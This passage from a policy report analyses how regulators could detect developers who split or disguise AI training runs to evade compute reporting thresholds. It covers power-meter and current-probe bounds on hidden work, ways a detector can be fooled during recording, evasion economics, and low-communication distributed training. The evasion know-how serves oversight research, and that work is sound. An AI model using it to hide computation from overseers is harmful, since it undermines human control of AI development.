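| Source of evidence | Untrusted parties it addresses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Colluding providers and owners, if the chip maker is honest | Signing exists; protected counting of operations needs years of development |
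| Physical sensors and network taps | Colluding providers and owners, even if the chip maker is not trusted | Sensors tested on single chips; taps mostly at the design stage |
| Chip registry | Owners with undeclared machines | Possible with more engineering, but existing chips are hard to trace |
| Inspections | Careless and reluctant providers; owners of known sites | Possible now, where the inspector has access |
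| Whistleblowers and interviews | Reluctant or colluding providers, and owners | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Colluding parties and states that protect them | In use now for other purposes, with uncertain reach |

### Sensors outside the chip

An inspector can fit a power meter to a data centre's supply without relying on the operator's software. The difficulty is that the energy needed per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. If declared work takes up a share h of a machine's capacity, then the hidden work, also as a share of capacity, is at most

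β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ].

The limit set by energy is sh + b, where s is the uncertainty in the energy used by declared work, divided by the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation, and b is the equivalent uncertainty about the machine's idle power. The limit set by time is (1 − h)γ, because hidden work has to fit into the capacity that declared work leaves free. The factor γ is how much faster the hidden work can run in a simpler number format.

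Their measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, give s ≈ 2.1, b ≈ 0.26 and γ = 2. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16. If a machine declares work filling 42% of its capacity, the meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work of up to 2.8 times that amount. Real hardware may not reach this worst case, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

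If the verifier can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions apply, the bound falls to 0.059. About 54,000 H100s running at peak speed for a year can perform 1.7 × 10^27 operations, and 5.9% of that is 10^26, the American threshold. If the figure held at that scale, a data centre that large could still hide one run at the threshold every year.

More detailed electrical readings show more clearly what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current about 200,000 times a second. The detection program was trained only on permitted work, with no examples of evasion, and flagged everything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. In a continuous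 test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Those results are impressive for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate a cluster of 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. An inspector would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work on the operator's own hardware. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the program raises constant alarms, so the inspector notices the mistake. But if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the program can learn to classify training as normal. Kimpson found that the program could then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. To prevent this, an inspector would need to control what the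 machine runs during the recording, which takes more access than attaching a probe.

Network taps, devices that copy network traffic, could help against parallel splitting because they record what a site sends out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that would cover every link between a data centre and the outside. Taps between chips inside the data centre would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect the most thorough versions to require redesigned networking hardware. The inspector also needs either unencrypted traffic or the keys to decrypt it.

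Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could be ready. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while new on-chip features would take several years. Baker and colleagues expect off-chip devices to need substantial research and think that millions of them may be required. The more cautious estimate looks more accurate so far, since Kimpson's test was still on a single chip more than a year after both reports. However, nobody has yet made the focused effort that Harack and colleagues assume.

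### Registries and inspections

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. It addresses owners who build undeclared clusters and gives inspectors a complete list to sample from. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed combining a registry with inspections. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in its memory, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would check that the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records.

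Sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a share q of an owner's chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If one chip in ten took part, 44 checks give a 99% chance of picking at least one that did. If one in a hundred took part, the same chance takes 459 checks. The number of checks barely depends on how many chips the owner has.

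The calculation assumes that every chip is on the list and that its snapshots are intact. Shavit noted in 2023 that owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. That stock is now far larger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry as a near-term option, and customs records can already show unusual chip movements. The paper also reports an estimate that a system that checks chips' locations by timing their replies to trusted servers could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

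Ordinary inspections need no new technology. An inspector can count machines, compare them with purchase records and look for rooms that are not on the building's plans. This works well against careless providers, and against reluctant ones that would rather not lie directly to an inspector. Without reliable logs from the chips, it cannot establish what they computed last month. Financial audits help fill this gap. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

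### Staff and intelligence services

A large training run involves many people, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Whistleblowers help against colluding providers and hardware owners because they may know what happened even if every record is false. But a run just above the threshold needs fewer people than a frontier model, and automation may reduce the number further.

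The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would come to only $100,000 to $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career at an AI company. A whistleblower programme for compute reporting would therefore need larger penalties or a separate reward fund.

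Interviews can also get information from people who did not intend to reveal anything, because a group has to keep its story consistent. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up such measures fairly quickly but should not make an agreement depend on them alone.

Intelligence services can gather information without the cooperation of the provider or its government. Wasil and colleagues list satellite and infrared images, energy use, customs data and financial transactions among the sources a country can use on its own. These sources are best for finding large facilities, and much less useful for showing that a particular job on a known cluster was training or how many operations it used.

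### Intrusion, abuse, cost and reach

Developers object that verification would expose their code and model parameters. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to users of thousands of chips, and run them so that the inspector learns little more than whether the developer passed. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer's own machines would first produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. The developer would then load the data into the neutral centre, which would check it against the commitments, run the tests and release only the results. This would answer the objection if it worked, but the hardware and procedures it needs are not yet in place, so for now an inspector who wants proof may have to see the code and parameters.

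Governments could also abuse these powers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the possibility that large AI firms would capture the regulator, or that authorities would suppress academic and open-source research. Much of the concern is about chips that a government could disable remotely, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step. A reporting rule can avoid this problem because the regulator needs to know about a training run but doesn't need the ability to stop it. A registry is harder to make safe, since an oppressive government could misuse the list of owners.

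The methods vary widely in cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is out of proportion to a reporting rule. Fitting a sensor to each rack instead of each chip would be much cheaper but would give less precise readings. Audits, sample inspections and rewards for whistleblowers cost even less and are enough for most careless or reluctant providers. A regulator could start with these and reserve expensive hardware for the largest sites.

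All of these methods are weakest where a state protects the evader, because the state can refuse inspections, keep its chips off a registry and punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative countries, and the US rule of November 2026 already restricts some supplies to overseas data centres. But controls on new chips don't affect the chips that uncooperative countries already have. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give one state reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival computes. A regulator might therefore learn that such a country has a large cluster but be unable to find out whether anyone has used it to train a model above the threshold.

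## The evader's motive, money, time and knowledge

Most developers have little reason to evade a compute reporting rule. Reporting costs a firm some staff time and legal fees, and the largest developers already publish much of what SB 53 asks for. In Europe, a firm that stayed below the AI Act's threshold would still face most of the regulation that companies complain about. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* traces that burden mainly to data protection law, sectoral rules and national policies.

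An evader may care more about the consequences of a report than about the report itself. A developer might want to hide the timing of its next model from competitors, or avoid the safety evaluations that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. An actor that the law bars from large amounts of compute has the strongest motive, because an honest report would end its project.

### When evasion pays

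A developer that cares only about money gains by evading a rule if

B > E + pL.

B is the benefit of avoiding the report, E is the extra cost of hiding the run, p is the chance that the regulator catches the developer, and L is everything the developer loses if caught, including fines, contracts and reputation.

A run of 10^26 operations on rented H100s at 40% of peak speed takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. If reporting the run and meeting the duties that come with the report would cost the developer $2 million, and hiding the run would make it 10% more expensive, the developer would spend $14 million to save $2 million. It would lose money even if nobody checked. A one-in-five chance of being caught and given California's maximum fine of $1 million would add an average of $200,000 to that loss.

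The result depends heavily on E. If splitting the run over time adds only 1% to its cost, or $1.4 million, the right-hand side falls to $1.6 million and evasion becomes barely profitable. California's fine hardly matters in either case, so any deterrence has to come from the other losses. If exposure would cost the developer $50 million in lost business, the expected loss is $10 million, five times the saving. European fines are much larger than California's, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million.

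The calculation changes for an actor that cannot get the compute legally. Suppose the model is worth $1 billion more to this actor than it would normally cost to train. Hiding the run doubles the training cost, which adds $140 million. The actor has a one in two chance of being caught and, if caught, would lose $300 million in fines and confiscated hardware. The expected cost of evasion is $290 million, less than a third of the benefit. Evasion would still be worthwhile if the regulator were certain to find out, as long as it did so after the actor had the finished model.

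If the regulator can catch the evader early enough to stop the run, the evader gets the benefit only when it escapes detection, and the condition becomes

(1 − p)B > E + pL.

With the same numbers, evasion is no longer worth the risk once p exceeds about 66%. Early detection therefore deters this actor more than a larger fine would. If detection came late, evasion would still be well worth the risk even if L doubled to $600 million.

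Some methods cost far too much for anyone who only wants to avoid paperwork. Rahman estimates that a developer would need $3.8 billion of hardware to reach 10^26 operations using only clusters too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule. He calls the extra costs "economically unpalatable" today, but thinks developers might pay them if regulation began to hold back their work.

The condition also treats evasion as a single decision, though a regulator and a firm may face each other for years. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, an economics paper, models a firm that can change its methods after being caught, so the regulator has to detect the evasion again. When the law caps penalties, as SB 53 does, the firm may comply from the start, stop evading once caught, or keep changing its methods. Better monitoring can stop the constant changes, but only if the regulator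 invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, extra monitoring may just create more enforcement work.

### Small groups, companies and states

Different evaders have very different resources. The descriptions below are typical cases, and real actors can combine them.

| | Small group | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to a few million dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Billions of dollars, with no need for a profit |
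| Staff | A few people who trust one another | Hundreds of people, any of whom might talk | Thousands of people, bound by secrecy laws |
| Access to hardware | Small rentals | Large rentals, sometimes through subsidiaries; some companies own data centres | Its own data centres, and domestic cloud companies that it can command |
| Legal cover | Very little | Lawyers, and ordinary business reasons for using several clouds | Can refuse inspections on its territory |
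| Knowledge of the monitoring | Published rules and research | The same, plus experience as a large cloud customer | The same, plus intelligence services |

The cloud-based threat models fit a company better than a small group or a state. A small group could not pay $140 million for a run at the American threshold, although a run at the European threshold would cost a tenth as much. A state can use machines that no foreign regulator sees, so it has little need to split its work.

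Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research and development compute spending at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. An evader that experimented as much as those companies would need to spend more than $280 million on compute in total to produce a $140 million final run, and its experiments would also leave records with cloud providers. A company that copies known methods ought to need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, so it is unclear how much an imitator would save.

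RAND grades adversaries more formally, on a scale it developed for the theft of AI secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and matches each to a level of security. The scale comes from an earlier RAND report on stolen model parameters. It runs from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that helped write that report. The top grade covers operations comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

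This approach is useful because it makes the defender name its adversary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask what a company would need to protect a particular secret from an adversary of a particular grade, rather than how much security every company should have. A regulator could likewise list the evaders its rule is meant to stop, then judge the cost of monitoring against that list.

The grades fit compute structuring badly, because a thief has to break into someone else's systems, while an evader trains its own model on machines it has rented lawfully. On RAND's scale, money, skill and state support also rise together. A large AI company may have more than $1 billion to spend and excellent engineers, but no experience with covert operations and no protection from the courts. It would belong at the top of the scale for money and near the bottom for secrecy, so a regulator would do better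 to rate each row of the table separately.

### What an evader knows

An evader needs to know how to train the model under awkward conditions and how the regulator looks for hidden runs. A regulator should not count on the technical knowledge staying scarce. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that new training methods are often simple to describe and useful in many settings, so they can spread through a conversation or a conference talk. Much of the work on low-communication training is also public. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* concludes that these methods make parallel splitting much more feasible, though its authors are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

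The evader's knowledge of the monitoring also matters, since Rahman and Tajdari's program caught far fewer disguised jobs when the evader knew how it worked. Any limit in a regulation is public, and former employees of cloud companies know what those companies record. In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A compute monitoring system has few secrets that could serve as a key, so its designers should test it against evaders who know the limits. Where they can, they should also rely on quantities that even these evaders would find hard to change, such as the number of chips on the bill.

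### How long a training run can usefully take

Seferis and Fist based their 18-month deadline on *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a study of how long a developer should train a model that has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting early gives the developer more time to train, but starting late lets it buy better chips, use better algorithms and perhaps spend more money. A run that is too long will lose to a rival's run that started later and finished at the same time.

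Suppose the useful computation that a developer can do per day grows at a rate g, and that the developer has to fix its hardware, methods and budget when it starts. A run that lasts T years starts T years before the deadline, when a day of training was worth only e^(−gT) times as much as on the last day. The useful computation in the whole run is therefore proportional to

T e^(−gT).

This is largest when T = 1/g. Since growth comes from hardware, software and spending, the best length is

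T = 1/(gH + gS + gI),

where gH is the growth rate of chip performance per dollar, gS is the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed, and gI is the growth rate of spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

Rahman uses growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending. Their natural logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. T is the reciprocal of that sum, 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.

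Newer figures barely change this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 1.49 for hardware and still 3.5 for spending. The hardware figure averages uneven progress. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer might therefore do better to time its run to the next generation of chips than to rely on the average.

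The software rate is harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. They measured the cost of using models, so this is only indirect evidence about training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two others, one of which concerns training compute, and all three are between about 3 and 4.

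| Case | Hardware | Software | Spending | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman's current rates | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| Rates of November 2026 | 1.49 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 months |
| The same, with faster software progress | 1.49 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 months |
| Rates of November 2026, ignoring spending | 1.49 | 3 | – | 8.0 months |
| Rahman's rates under a restrictive treaty | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 24 months |

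Among the current rates, the estimate depends most on whether spending is counted. Epoch AI now thinks rising budgets matter less, because a developer can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started. Its main estimate leaves out spending and gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a developer can add chips during the run but cannot change its software. Their formula gives about six months at the November 2026 rates.

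The last row of the table shows Rahman's model of a treaty that holds back AI research and investment worldwide. When everyone else slows down, a hidden run stays competitive for longer, so its best length rises to 740 days. If such a treaty slowed the frontier, regulators would have to watch for much slower and smaller runs than they do under today's reporting rules.

### Why an evader might take longer

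Useful computation falls off slowly at first as a run exceeds the best length, so a run twice that long still achieves 74% of the maximum. If the best length is eight months, an 18-month run achieves about 65% of the maximum and a three-year run about 14%. Seferis and Fist's claim that a three-year delay makes an evader uncompetitive is therefore reasonable for a developer that wants to lead the field, but an 18-month run would set such a developer back less than the short estimates of the best length suggest.

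The calculation matters less for an evader that is not competing to reach the frontier. A training run can now cross the American threshold and still use far less compute than the largest runs. Epoch AI lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and training compute at the frontier has been growing fivefold a year.

Developers may also not behave as the formula assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared the formula with the lengths of past runs. Nearly all the upper bounds held, but the data did not support the underlying account of how researchers choose the length of a run. Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, so the typical run of 100 days that Seferis and Fist describe may soon be out of date.

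The formula also assumes that the developer buys its chips. Sevilla and colleagues expect a developer that rents a small part of a cloud's capacity to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on many more machines. The evader in most of the cloud-based models rents, so it has a commercial interest in a short, fast run, which a limit on speed would catch most easily. If it structures its training to stay below such a limit, it has to train more slowly and lose one of the main advantages of renting.

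### From a deadline to a speed limit

Seferis and Fist get their speed limit by dividing the compute threshold by the shortest time they want a run to take. For 10^26 operations, other deadlines give very different limits:

| Time available | Average speed needed (operations per second) | H100s at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.2 × 10^19 | 29,000 |
| 8 months | 4.7 × 10^18 | 12,000 |
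| 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 | 5,300 |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2,600 |

If the regulator is sure that every evader will finish within 100 days, it needs to look only at customers with about 29,000 H100s or more. To catch an evader who can take 18 months, it has to lower that threshold to less than a fifth of that number. To force the work beyond three years, it has to lower the threshold to about 2,600.

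Each step down in cluster size brings in more honest customers, because the same stock of chips could make about eleven times as many clusters of 2,600 chips as of 29,000.

A regulator could avoid some of this burden by applying the limit to the chips' peak speed. A provider that counts the chips on the bill would rate 2,600 H100s at their peak of 2.6 × 10^18 operations per second, although a training run on them would reach only 40% of that. The regulator could therefore set the limit at 2.6 × 10^18 instead of 1.1 × 10^18 and still force a run at that efficiency to take three years. An evader that used its chips more efficiently would finish sooner, so the regulator should set the limit somewhat lower.

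A slow run also gives the regulator more time to find it. Suppose the regulator has a 5% chance each month of discovering a hidden run, through a whistleblower or an audit, for instance. The chance of discovery over n months is

1 − 0.95^n,

which is about 16% for 100 days, 60% for 18 months and 84% for three years. An evader that slows down to stay below a speed limit therefore increases p in the condition for evasion to pay. Rahman notes an effect in the opposite direction, which is that a faster operation needs more hardware and more sites, and so is easier to notice in any given month. The monthly chance would not really be constant, and an evader would look for the length that gives the lowest total risk.

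### Falling costs

Evaders need less and less money and time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, others can reproduce it more cheaply as hardware, algorithms and knowledge improve. More actors then find it worth acquiring, including some the authorities want to keep it from. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same, and enforcing them may eventually take more work than governments can sustain.

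At the growth rates above, chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by about 3, so the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of roughly 4.5 a year. A model that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $31 million in a year and $7 million in two years, an amount a well-funded small group could afford.

The two causes affect a reporting rule differently, though. Cheaper hardware lets more actors reach 10^26 operations. On its own, it would reduce the cost of such a run from $140 million to about $63 million in two years. Better algorithms let actors train an equally capable model with fewer operations. After two years, a developer could match today's 10^26 model with about 1.1 × 10^25, far below the Californian threshold and only just above the European one. Actors who can wait two years could therefore do so instead of structuring. They can train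 the model quickly, cheaply and without owing California a report, which is a better plan than spending three years on a hidden run.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and cloud access rules buy time but may not contain a capability permanently. If costs fall at the combined rate gH + gS, a measure that multiplies an evader's costs by m delays an evader with a fixed budget by about

ln m / (gH + gS) years.

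At current rates, doubling the cost adds a delay of less than six months, and a tenfold increase adds about a year and a half. These controls mostly affect actors who can only just afford the capability, and would have little effect on a wealthy state.

Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Automatically totalling each customer's compute fits this better than inspections do, because an extra customer adds little to the cost of a database but may take an inspector weeks. Sytsma also recommends using the time gained to protect the other inputs an actor needs to turn an AI capability into harm, because those inputs may stay scarce for longer than the models.

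### What evaders have done so far

The public record from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about export controls, and it shows what actors will do to get legally restricted compute. Chinese companies can't buy the most advanced American chips, so some have rented them abroad. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

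Tan describes these rentals as legal as of May 2026, even in US data centres. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, they are choosing providers partly by what a government could see, as a structurer would. But they didn't need to hide the size of their rentals, and the known cases are large contracts with single providers, such as Tencent's for 15,000 chips.

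The US government has since closed part of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", so lawyers may still argue about whether all of those rentals were allowed.

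Chip diversion is a more serious accusation. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of sending advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. These are suspicions, and they concern where the chips went, not how much compute anyone used to train a model.

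The Megaspeed case suggests that governments can be slow to act. By the US government's account, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the department might have held back to protect relations with China. A 100-day training run could have started and finished several times during this investigation. If a regulator took as long to act on suspected structuring, it might punish the evader but would not stop the model from being trained.

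These cases show that some actors have the money and motive to seek restricted compute and will use foreign data centres to get it, but none involves a developer that split or disguised a training run to avoid a compute report. They therefore support the assumptions about barred actors more than those about ordinary firms. An actor willing to move chips secretly might also be willing to split a training run, but it may not need to if it has its own machines.

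The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody splits runs to avoid reporting, because a successfully hidden run would not appear in the public record. The American order's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and no regulator yet has pooled records that it could search for a split run.

The November rule may provide better evidence because it gives restricted customers a reason to keep their rentals small. The grace period for existing rentals ends in mid-February 2027. If many of those customers then move to several unconnected operators and stay just below the limit at each, regulators will have their first large-scale example of companies splitting compute to avoid a rule, though one that would require a licence rather than a report.

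## How much data a split training run must exchange

An evader who splits a training run in parallel needs the pieces to keep exchanging updates, and the amount of data exchanged affects both how feasible the split is and how easily providers can notice it. If the amount is very large, the pieces need high-capacity links that few customers can get, and the providers at both ends see an unusual flow of data. If it is small, ordinary connections between data centres are enough, and providers can more easily mistake the flow for other customer traffic. The assumed amount matters little for sequential splitting, because each job hands over the partly trained model only once.

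### Traffic in ordinary training

The usual way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism, in which several groups of machines each hold a complete copy of the model. At every training step, each group processes its own batch of data and computes how the model's parameters should change. The groups then exchange these changes, called gradients, and average them. Each group applies the average to its copy, so all the copies start the next step identical.

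A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself. Over a whole run, each copy sends roughly

V = NbS bytes,

where N is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes per parameter and S is the number of steps. It receives about as much.

For the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, two bytes per parameter and a million steps, this comes to 800 petabytes. If the run lasts 100 days, a step takes 8.6 seconds, so each copy has to send about 740 gigabits per second on average.

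Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an extreme example. A single update of a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, and the full training run would take 5,000 years.

The chips training each copy of the model also exchange a great deal of data, but this traffic stays within one site. Each site therefore needs enough chips, with fast links between them, to train the entire model. This limits how finely a developer can divide a run by data parallelism.

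### Exchanging updates every H steps

If the copies train separately for H steps before each exchange, the total falls to

V = NbS/H.

For the 400-billion-parameter example:

| Steps between exchanges (H) | Data each copy sends over the run | Average rate over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 800 petabytes | 740 gigabits per second |
| 30 | 27 petabytes | 25 gigabits per second |
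| 100 | 8 petabytes | 7.4 gigabits per second |
| 500 | 1.6 petabytes | 1.5 gigabits per second |

When copies of a model train separately, their parameters diverge, and averaging them can produce a worse model. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that mostly avoids this. Every copy starts from the same parameters, trains alone for H steps, and then sends the difference between its starting and finishing parameters. A second optimizer averages these differences and updates the shared model with the result, taking into account the direction of earlier updates. All the copies start the next round from the updated model.

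The main DiLoCo test used a model with only 150 million parameters and eight copies that exchanged updates every 500 steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02 for DiLoCo and 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute and time. Training one copy for eight times as long took the same compute and gave 14.72, so training in parallel still led to worse predictions.

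Quality also fell as the exchanges became rarer, with perplexity rising 2.9% when they went from every 50 steps to every 1,000. Seferis and Fist say their detection procedure fails when the pieces of a run exchange almost nothing. DiLoCo exchanges more than that, and Douillard and colleagues regard a single exchange at the end of training as inferior.

The experiments were too small to show whether the method would work for large models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and compared their loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce. With eight copies exchanging data every 30 steps, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. With two copies, the largest model did slightly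 better than in ordinary training.

They fitted formulas to these results, used them to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and trained those models as a check. Two copies again did slightly better than ordinary training. With four copies, the loss was 0.18% higher than in ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% higher at 10 billion, so the gap did not keep shrinking with size. The gap is still small, since by their fitted formula about 6% more compute would make up for it at 10 billion.

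Charles and colleagues also simulated a model with 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary training needed a link of about 127 gigabits per second, while exchanging data every 100 steps needed only 2. To keep them computing 95% of the time, the figures were 324 and 34, only a tenfold reduction. In the basic method, all the data for an exchange has to move at once while the chips wait, so exchanging less often reduces the total traffic but not the peak. A developer therefore has to pay for either a faster link or idle chips.

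### Google's tests and the runs over the internet

Companies have commercial reasons to develop these methods. In standard training, one failed chip can stall the whole cluster, and in a very large cluster some chip is nearly always failing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a version in which the copies send updates to a central program without waiting for one another. It needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and matched standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a run with eight copies spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for standard training. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

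Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It says existing connections between data centres can fairly easily provide that speed.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test outside the big companies, in which up to 20 participants at a time trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. Training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. In each round the participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

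Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. Consilience, an earlier internet run with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

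At least one later run has more parameters. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports training a model with 100 billion parameters over the internet in mid-2026. But the developers stopped after two days to save money, having trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of the number used for Covenant-72B. They also used a different method, which divides the model itself among the machines and so must move data between sites during every step.

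A newer project on Covenant's network avoids joint training. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, independent participants spent 70 days in the summer of 2026 competing to improve a 10-billion-parameter model, each starting from the best version so far. This is closer to sequential splitting, though the participants worked openly.

No group appears to have published an internet run that used more compute than Covenant-72B. The table compares these runs with the legal thresholds. It includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, and the test in Google's paper that used the most compute.

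| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Times larger: EU threshold | Times larger: California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 | 3,300 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 | 210 |
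| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Even if both trends continued, decentralized runs would need about five and a half years to catch up, and Epoch AI does not expect this to happen before 2030.

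Fixed legal thresholds are much closer. If the twentyfold growth continued from Covenant-72B, an internet run would pass the European threshold in about March 2027 and the Californian one around the end of that year. There is good reason to doubt this forecast, because the trend implied a run of about 4 × 10^24 operations by December 2026 and none seems to have appeared. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is gathering enough chips, since bandwidth looks manageable. It calculates that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak speed, which would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one.

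These projects publish their methods and results, and most depend on attracting participants, so they are not evasion. They matter to a regulator as evidence of what the methods can do, and an evader with money could rent chips instead of looking for volunteers.

### Whether a provider would notice the remaining traffic

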